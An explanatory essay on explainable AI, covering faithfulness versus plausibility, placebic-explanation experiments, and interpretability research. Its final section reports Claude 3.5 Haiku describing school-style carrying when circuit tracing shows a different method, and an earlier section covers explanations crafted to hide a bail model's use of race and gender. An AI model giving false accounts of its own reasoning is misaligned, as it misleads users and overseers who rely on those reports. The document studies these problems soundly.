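# Technical and social demands for explanation of AI models

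## Two things people want when they ask an AI model why

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to tell people why a model gave a particular output. This is difficult because nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to score a job application or answer a question. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. The trained network then turns each input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers can read every number in that chain, including the intermediate values called activations, and still not know what the calculation as a whole is doing. The weights, the activations and the steps that connect them are called the model's internals.

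People want explanations of AI models for different purposes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, observed that machine learning researchers had mostly wanted them to debug models and find out which input features matter. Scholars of law and ethics wanted them to judge whether a decision was lawful, to contest it, or to settle who is liable. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

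### One rejection, four answers

A warehouse company uses a model to score job applications and interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant scores 54, gets a rejection, and writes back to ask why. The company could send her any of these replies:

- The model took the 200 months since her first job, subtracted the 14 months she has spent out of work, weighted the resulting 186 months in work against the 200, and arrived at 54.
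- If she had been out of work for 10 months instead of 14, and everything else on her form had stayed the same, she would have scored 60 and got an interview.
- Training a new worker is expensive, the company believes that people with steady work histories stay longer, and it applies the same rule to everyone.
- The head of recruitment is responsible for the decision, and the applicant has 30 days to ask for a person to read her application again.

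Each reply can be true while the others are false or missing. The company can find the ten-month figure by resubmitting her form with different numbers, without seeing the arithmetic, which a vendor may keep secret. The belief about steady work histories can be sincere but mistaken, and ten months would still have been enough. A manager who misunderstands the software might defend a forklift licence requirement, which is reasonable for warehouse staff, even though the model did not use licences. The appeal can work well even if nobody at the company knows how the 54 was calculated. And the company could send a complete and correct account of the arithmetic without a name or reply address.

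The applicant makes a *technical demand* if she wants an accurate account of how the model produced its output that somebody could test against the model. She makes a *social demand* if she wants the explanation to meet a psychological or institutional need. The need is psychological when she wants to make sense of the rejection, to be reassured, or to be shown the respect of a proper reply. It is institutional when she needs grounds for an appeal, or when the company needs to show a regulator that it gave reasons.

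The two kinds of demand differ in what the person asking wants, so one sentence can meet both. The ten-month reply can be tested, and it also helps her decide whether to appeal. Wachter and colleagues also wanted explanations to serve more than one purpose. They listed three aims for explanations given to a person affected by a decision: helping that person understand it, contest it, and learn what to change next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

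Understanding is the more awkward of the two, because a person can feel that she understands a decision and be wrong. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the information an explanation method conveys from what the recipient takes away. People fill gaps in an explanation from their own experience, and they tend to attribute intentions to machines. The paper cites an experiment in which both computer science students and laypeople did this, more strongly when the explanation was in ordinary language. The applicant who is told that a gap in employment lowered her score may conclude that the system judged her to be lazy, though nothing in its calculation represents laziness.

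### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the two standard terms for this problem. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. In the hiring case, the company could train a language model on rejection letters its recruiters wrote, then have it write a letter to go with each new score. The letters would sound right, but nothing in the training would make them reflect how the scoring model produced the score.

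Jacovi and Goldberg thought that confusing plausibility with faithfulness was dangerous. They describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it with legal consequences. Asking the judge whether the explanation seems faithful would not help, they argue, because people who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when the questionnaire asks about faithfulness.

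Better decisions by people who have an explanation don't show that the explanation accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the ones that drove its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve even though every highlight misrepresents what drove the answer.

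Many researchers score explanations by plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that included some quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The paper argues that a method tuned to produce explanations people like will also produce likeable explanations for mistakes, and that users who assume the explanations are truthful will accept those mistakes. It also cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such explanations raised 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

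Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what a large model computes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expected that anyone who looked hard enough would find inputs for which it is wrong. They asked for ways to judge when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Researchers have since proposed many numerical criteria, but these rank the same explanations differently, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

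### Behaviour and internals

"True of the model" can still mean either faithful to the model's input-output behaviour or faithful to its internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's own. For inputs from some range of data, the intermediate values $s_i$ that the explanation gives for each layer $i$ should be close to the model's activations $x_i$ at that layer.

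The warehouse model is small enough to show the difference. Let $G$ be the months out of work and $T$ the months since the first job. Here are two models that the company might own:

$$\text{score}_A = 75 - 1.5\,G$$

$$\text{score}_B = 75 + 1.5\,(T - G) - 1.5\,T$$

With $G = 14$ and $T = 200$, model A computes 75 − 21 = 54. Model B computes 75 + 279 − 300 = 54. The terms in $T$ cancel, so the two models agree on every application anyone could submit. But model B calculates with the length of the applicant's career, a fair stand-in for her age, and model A does not. (Model B is the one that the first reply describes.)

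The ten-month reply is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output. It is exactly true of both models, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Wachter and colleagues presented this as an advantage. They wrote that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on "the external facts that led to that decision", and that a company can provide such explanations without conveying millions of variables to a layperson.

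*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one around a single input, and SHAP, which masks parts of the input in many combinations and averages the effect on the output. If the average applicant has been out of work for 6 months and so scores 66, SHAP would assign −12 to this applicant's gap and 0 to the length of her career. It would assign the same numbers for model B, which uses career length twice in its computation.

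This hardly matters to the applicant, since neither model treats her differently from a younger person with the same gap, but it matters to whoever maintains the system. Suppose later training shifts the weight on months in work from 1.5 to 1.4. The terms in model B no longer cancel, so each month since her first job now lowers her score by a tenth of a point, and she loses 20 points for the length of her career. Nobody could have predicted this from the counterfactual or the attribution. The problem is worse with a real network, because no one can test every input, and two models that agree on all the tested inputs may differ on the rest.

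Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They reported this assumption without defending it, and models A and B are a counterexample. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses a similar pair, two scientific models that compute the same input-output map through different internal structure.

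The counterfactual and the attribution are both *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) say in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that post-hoc methods typically aim at behavioural faithfulness, and that an account built from behaviour alone describes what the model does but not how it does it.

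Language models make the question harder, because a user can ask one why it gave an answer. The reply is a *self-explanation*, the model's own statement of why or how it gave an output. Researchers usually test such statements by editing the input. In one test, they insert a few words and count the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests only check whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could pass even if the computation behind its answers had little in common with the computation behind its explanations. They consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

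*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the tests on the grounds that if an edit to the input changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on the edited part. The paper also warns that looking inside a model is not guaranteed to work, since one method meant to read a model's knowledge from its activations picked up unrelated features. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) puts more weight on behaviour and counts a self-explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs.

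Much of this disagreement is about what "faithfulness" means. Resubmitting the applicant's form does establish a fact about the model, which is that the gap matters. But no number of resubmissions will reveal whether the company runs model A or model B. It is hard to assess a claim of faithfulness without knowing which level it refers to.

### What the recipient can use

The social demand is no less legitimate than the technical one. The applicant who asks for a person to reread her form has a proper interest in the answer, and even a perfect account of the arithmetic would not satisfy it. She may be owed a *justification*, meaning reasons why the decision is right or permitted, as opposed to what caused it. (When courts use such models, there is also the question of whether a model's output can itself count as a reason.) *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts this distinction and reports an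 argument by Henin and Le Métayer that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that people must also be able to demand a justification and contest the result. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that the two sides may disagree about what a useful justification is. The company may think that training costs settle the matter, while the applicant, if she spent those 14 months nursing a parent, may want to know why they count the same as any others.

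An appeal also needs evidence that is missing from explanations of the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) ranks the claims a person can make to challenge a decision. The highest is that the decision was wrong about her, because she would in fact have stayed for years. The next is that the decision misjudged what her application warranted. The lowest two are that some application close to hers would receive an unwarranted decision, and that the model is inaccurate in her region of the data. The paper argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the lowest two. Evidence that several equally good models disagree about her, for instance, would better support the higher ones. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly notes that a figure for the model's uncertainty about a case can help to get the decision overturned,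 though it is hardly an explanation.

A faithful explanation can also fail because its recipient cannot use it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why a classifier had marked a product review as fake or genuine. One coloured each word of the review by its weight in the decision, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the input. The other was a short text in everyday language, such as a note that the reviewer of a toy bag had bought it both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday.

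Each of 166 online shoppers compared the two versions side by side for six reviews, rating them on six scales from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better). The text was rated better on all six, with averages from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Trust averaged 1.22. One participant said of the highlighting, "I cannot understand what it means". Five of the six scales correlated so strongly that they probably measure one general liking for the text rather than five separate advantages.

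Naveed and colleagues describe the highlights as "Formally Faithful Yet Socially Unintelligible". Their data support the second half of that phrase well, but they took the first half from the method's reputation and did not measure faithfulness for either version. The comparison is also weakened by its use of two classifiers. The highlights came from one and the texts from the other, ChatGPT, which both judged the reviews and explained its judgments. The researchers had interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to explain itself in those terms. They acknowledge that the instructions did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Yet one of the three statements behind the understandability score, on which the text averaged 1.31, was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants could not know whether it did,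 though they could tell that the text was more useful to them than the coloured words.

### Four questions for any case

Real cases mix these demands, and four questions help to analyse them. Who asked for an explanation, and for what purpose? What did they receive? Was it true of the model's behaviour, its internals, or neither? How did it affect trust or an audit?

The last question must be answered separately because the others do not settle it. Trust is *warranted* when it rises with the system being right and falls with its being wrong, and the imaginary highlighter with its random words and punctuation would produce warranted trust through false explanations. An *audit* is an examination by someone other than the user to establish whether a system meets a stated standard, and even a well-measured explanation can be evidence about something other than that standard. El Kacemi, Mohammadi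 Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty made the SHAP explanations measurably less faithful but did not change the disparities between demographic groups. An auditor who tracked the quality of the explanations would have seen it change without learning anything about fairness.

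## Experiments with explanations that carry no information

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether a reason needs any content. Their best-known experiment took place at a library copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter watched the copier from a table until somebody put down their papers and was about to pay, then walked over and asked to use the machine first, saying there were either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only this request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I have to make copies" or "because I'm in a rush".

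The researchers called the reason about making copies *placebic*, after the placebo. It looked like a real reason, but everyone who wants to use a copier has to make copies, so the person at the machine learned no more from this request than from one without a reason. People who weighed what they heard should therefore have treated those two requests alike. But if people habitually grant favours that come with a reason, the placebic request should have worked as well as the one about being in a rush.

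The favour counted as small when the person at the machine had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as big when they had fewer. This is how many of the 120 people agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big. The real reason seemed to help with big favours, though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

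Half of the 40 people who heard the placebic reason refused, but many later writers have remembered only the results for small favours. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) traces the misreading through a marketing professor's book and a paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation.

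The post also estimates the uncertainty in these results. The placebic reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, so the gain is only just distinguishable from chance. There was no gain for big favours, but the 33-point difference between small and big favours has a standard error of 19 and could be due to chance. The size of the favour also depended partly on how many pages people had brought with them, so people asked for big favours may have differed in other ways from those asked for small ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an empty reason increases agreement to small favours, and even weaker evidence that this effect disappears for big ones.

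### Did people stop thinking?

Langer and colleagues thought that people at the copier were following a script, agreeing to a favour when given a reason without attending to what the reason was. They called this mindlessness. Folkes disputed it in a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). If people respond only to the presence of a reason, any reason should work equally well. But in Folkes's first study, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed when the experimenter's reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick".

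Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared reasons like not wanting to wait with the requests from the 1978 experiment. The new reasons were less effective, and neither study reproduced the original results. Folkes concluded that people do think about the reasons they hear. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made their experiment famous.

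In *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, Benassi (1993) reproduced the pattern of compliance but argued that compliance was the wrong way to measure mindlessness. This seems right. Someone with 30 pages to copy loses little by letting a stranger with 5 go first. They may notice that the reason is silly and agree anyway, because the stranger was polite enough to offer one. Langer and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they wrote that their subjects might have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters considered relevant.

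### Empty explanations in a diet app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the copier experiment to software. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives.

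Ten people used the app without explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw explanations the researchers called real, which described how the algorithm used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs, and how certain its recommendation was.

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine in the placebic group agreed, as did all ten in the group with real explanations. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group with real explanations. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

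These numbers are small, and Eiband and colleagues did not test them for significance. The placebic text was also less empty than the one at the copier. Participants read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. Although the reason is empty, the promise of a better result is information that the group without explanations never received. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

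The researchers had built a mock-up with fixed screens and no algorithm, so the real explanations, even the detailed ones, described calculations that no software performed. The experiment varied how much information the explanations gave, but it couldn't test whether people responded to their accuracy.

Eiband and colleagues recommended that future studies compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. Otherwise, researchers may credit an explanation's content with an effect that any explanation would have had. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) made this comparison with texts that a language model wrote to accompany SHAP values. The task was to judge the size of a model's error. One condition had no text, another had text describing the case at hand, and the third had text describing a different case chosen at random.

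| Text | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of text made a detectable difference to accuracy. The text about the right case raised confidence. The text about the wrong case also seemed to raise it, though the evidence was weaker, and the two effects did not differ significantly. This is a harsher test than the one with the diet app, because the mismatched text contained plenty of information, but about a different prediction.

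People sometimes notice when an explanation is bad. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier and then estimate its accuracy. They underestimated it when the classifier's explanations made little sense to humans. A nonsensical explanation of an image is probably easier to notice than a fluent paragraph about the wrong case. But here too, people's trust matched the system's performance poorly, because they gave it lower accuracy estimates for its explanations when they could have counted its mistakes.

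### Explanations by purpose

People also prefer some kinds of explanation to others. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic and asked them to write about what a blue car did. One prompt asked why the car took these actions to reach its goal, which invites an explanation by purpose. Another asked how the situation influenced the car, which invites an explanation by mechanism. A third asked what changes to the scene would make the car act differently, which invites a counterfactual.

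A second group of 382 people rated the explanations for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were. In one animation the car turned a corner and stopped at a crossing. One writer's explanation, that it did so "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians crossing the street", averaged 4.8 out of 5. Another answer about the same scene, which included the counterfactual "If there were no pedestrians, then the car could have just immediately sped up", averaged 4.33.

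Across all 14 animations, people rated explanations by purpose only slightly above counterfactuals and just as highly as explanations by mechanism. But whichever prompt the writer had answered, the best predictor of a high rating was how much readers thought the text addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whether the researchers had described the vehicle as a car or a self-driving car made no difference.

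The low ratings for counterfactuals may be partly due to the prompts. For two of the prompts, writers had to explain what the car did, while for the counterfactual prompt they had to describe changes to the scene. The raters then judged all the answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with mechanistic explanations. Those experiments used simpler systems, such as an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

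No AI drove the blue car. The writers inferred its purposes from its movements, much as they would for a human driver, and the raters had only the same animation to judge by, so the ratings measure plausibility. The researchers acknowledge that a satisfying explanation may not help anyone predict what a vehicle will do next, and they found only weak evidence that explanations by purpose or mechanism increased trust more than counterfactuals did. They also warn that after a crash, a company could talk about the car's purposes to draw attention away from the people who designed it.

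### Trust when the AI is wrong

An experiment on warranted trust has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's suggestion. It treated a switch as warranted trust if the AI was right and as overtrust if it was wrong. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw highlights, bar charts or text. The most informative comparisons involve text and bar charts:

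| Explanation | Participants | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text | AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart | AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Participants without AI experience followed the text almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right. If the study had measured only how often they switched, the text would have looked like a success. The text helped participants with experience somewhat to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The bar charts didn't help them do this, and if anything, experienced participants who saw the charts switched more often when the suggestion was wrong. Dividing participants by both explanation and experience makes each percentage less certain, so gaps of a few points mean little.

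The content of an explanation can affect whether people rely on an AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by how much people relied on the system, though more reliance is an improvement only if the system is right. It compared counterfactuals that gave a single value with counterfactuals that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect vanished when the researchers hid key features of the case. If the mere presence of an explanation were enough, both kinds of counterfactual should have worked equally well.

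*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) could have tested whether trust follows accuracy, because participants in a simulated loan office worked with both a good model, about 90% accurate, and a bad one, about 65% accurate. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with explanations that people could query. But these averages combine the two models, so they don't show whether people trusted the good model more. The results are also preliminary, since the study had only 15 participants for its four conditions and relied on their own reports of trust. The paper gives the number of loan scenarios as 5 in one place and 15 in another.

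### Do people care whether an explanation is true?

Neither the copier experiment nor the diet app experiment tested whether people care if an explanation is true. The placebic reason at the copier was true, since the experimenter did have to make copies. In the diet app experiment, participants had no way to discover that the algorithm did not exist.

A better test would show some people the truth about a model and others a convincing falsehood. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) ran such a test in *How do I fool you?* with 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. They asked the students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then prepared a model that used race and gender and ignored the other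 two.

In the main comparison, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. One of the real rules classified an African American defendant as risky if he was male and did not pay rent. The most misleading explanation mentioned felony charges, earlier arrests and missed court dates.

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
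|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, without race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each description, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is very large. Each student saw only one description, so the gap is between different groups of students.

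These students clearly cared about what the model did, since the reasons they gave for their answers were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. Their demand was technical, and some of them got a false answer. The explanations matched the model's predictions on more than 97% of test cases, so they were close to faithful to its behaviour on that data, but two of the three concealed the facts that the students most objected to.

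If the placebic effect in the copier experiment really does shrink when the favour is big, it is probably because people listen more carefully and notice that "I have to make copies" is no reason to jump a queue. Being careful did not protect the law students in the same way. The stakes were high, they could take as long as they liked, and the researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations rather than causes. But the text contained no sign that it was misleading, and they could not see the model. People who receive an explanation of an AI model are usually in this position. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) treats it as the realistic case, and tests people who can follow an explanation but can't verify the answer on their own.

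Some people check an AI's claims when they can. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants could consult both the AI's explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more and the explanation less, although both correlations were weak. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

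Lakkaraju and Bastani let their remaining six law students explore different explanations of the bail model, for instance by asking how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but their answers were close to those of the students who had seen the model's actual rules.

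## A language model asked how it added two numbers

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and told it to answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9.

Children learn to add this way at school, and most users would have no reason to doubt the reply. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who report the exchange in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had already traced how this model computes 36+59 and found a different method.

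### How the model reached 95

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the tracing in detail. It breaks the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that are active when the text has some property a person can often name, such as a number ending in 6. For 36+59, the features form parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is good enough to pick out 95 rather than 85 or 105. (Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate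 precision, which helps to narrow down the size.)

In this account, the model gets the 9 in the tens place from its estimate of the sum's size, which does not depend on the last digit. It does not carry a 1 from the ones column, which is how the school method gets 9 rather than 8.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If the numbers $a$ and $b$ contribute $u(a)$ and $v(b)$, the total is $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$, and it follows that

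$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If a feature detected every sum of 5, both totals on the left would pass the threshold. But then at least one total on the right would pass too, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. So no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

### From a graph to an experiment

Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the output of Claude's neurons using 30 million features. On average, about 235 of these features are active at each token (a word or part of a word). They then used the features to build a substitute for Claude that is accurate for one prompt.

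This required two adjustments. The imitation is imperfect, so they added correction terms, called error nodes, wherever it fell short. They also copied Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and held them fixed. With both adjustments the substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, and the direct influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

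$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. The sum of all the influences on $t$ determines whether $t$ is active. An *attribution graph* is the map of these influences, traced back from an output such as 95 to the tokens in the prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers delete those that contribute little, then group similar features and label the groups by hand. For addition, they could check the labels unusually well by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated each feature.

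The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path became inactive, the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for rough size instead, the size path became inactive and the last-digit path kept working as before.

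The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 plus 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits. In any case, 98 would not rule out the school method, since a child who misread 36 as 39 would carry a 1 and also get 98. The better evidence against the school method is that each path kept working when the other was suppressed, whereas carrying makes the tens depend on the ones.

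### How far the evidence goes

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. One common failure occurs because the method holds attention fixed. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that features marking B as the correct option led to the answer, but it left out the main thing to be explained, how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

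The substitute could also reach the same output as Claude by different steps. In broader tests, the same change to the substitute and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers. The experiments on 36+59 were also coarse because they changed whole groups of features at once. The labels can be wrong too. Working only from examples of text, the researchers first labelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, and they corrected this only because addition let them check every case. They expect labelling to be much harder for something like a model's refusals, where they can't check every case.

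The account of 36+59 is better supported than most. A smaller model showed the same structure. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already found that language models add by using several rules of thumb in parallel, some about size and some about remainders. This is good evidence that the two paths contribute to the answer, but it doesn't rule out another process hidden in the error nodes, perhaps even one that resembles carrying.

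The original graph came from a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=", and a model might add the numbers differently in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore computed a graph for the conversation too, tracing back from the answer, 95, and found the same set of features.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate adjustment of its weights, and nothing kept the two consistent. This is plausible, but the researchers traced how the model produced the answer, 95, and not how it produced the words about carrying, so the origin of its explanation remains a guess.

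### A good justification and a false report

A teacher who wants to know whether 95 is right can use the model's reply. Every step is valid, and she can check the steps on paper or show them to a pupil. The reply justifies the answer better than the traced account does, because "about 92 and ends in 5" supports 95 only for someone who already trusts the estimate.

The model's reply would mislead an engineer who believed it and wanted to know why the model gets some sums wrong. She would look for the step that carries a 1 to the tens column and expect answers like 85 when that step failed. On the traced account, she should check the estimate and the table of endings instead. An estimate that is off by more than five could give the wrong tens digit, even in a sum that needs no carrying. A fault in the table could make the last digit wrong while leaving the size roughly right.

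She would also need to know what else those features do. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in all sorts of text, including academic references. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959+36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. An engineer who altered this feature to repair the model's arithmetic might therefore corrupt its citations, and she could not have learned of that risk from the model's reply about carrying.

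"How did you get that?" can be a request to justify an answer or to describe how it was produced. In a classroom it usually means "show me that this is right", and the model's training text must contain many replies to that request. But the model replied with a report in the past tense, "I added the ones". If the tracing is right, that report is false, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### A carry written down before the answer

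The model described carrying after it had written 95, so the description cannot have helped produce that answer. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything already written. If the model writes down a carry before it answers, the carry can affect the result.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether it does. The experiments used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of its training. The earliest version studied had learned from example answers, the next also from preferences between answers, and the final one also from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Dalton asked each version to add numbers with two, four or six digits, either giving the answer alone or showing step-by-step working first.

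The final version was more accurate when it showed its working. Of the problems it finished under both instructions, it got 86.9% right without working and 93.1% with it. The other two versions had no statistically significant change in accuracy.

Dalton first looked for carries inside the model. Simple classifiers, trained to read the carry into a column from the model's activations at the end of the question, were right 73.8% of the time for the final version, against 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. The activations therefore contain some information about carries, but this does not show that the model uses it. To test this, Dalton tried to switch the carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 in 64 pairs of problems where the switch should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the final version, and another never did.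 The carry may still play a part in a form that these methods could not isolate.

Written carries had a clearer effect. In the working, one line typically produces a carry ("write down 0, carry over 1") and the next applies it ("5 + 1 (carry) = 6"). Dalton prevented the model from attending to chosen lines while it wrote the rest. Blocking only the line that applied the carry did little more damage than blocking a random line, probably because the model could recover the carry from the line before. Blocking both was much worse:

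| Lines blocked | Exact answers, final version |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Random pair | 78.6% |
| Line producing the carry and line applying it | 53.6% |

The comparison uses at most 51 problems. Blocking the carry also disrupted other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing properly, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the carry's value.

Another test avoids this difficulty because it hides nothing. Dalton took ten problems that the earliest and final versions both answered correctly without written steps, but that the earliest version had got wrong when it wrote out its steps. When given those faulty steps to continue from, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems. The final version repeated it on seven and answered the other three correctly. The written steps clearly influenced the results and, in this case, made them worse.

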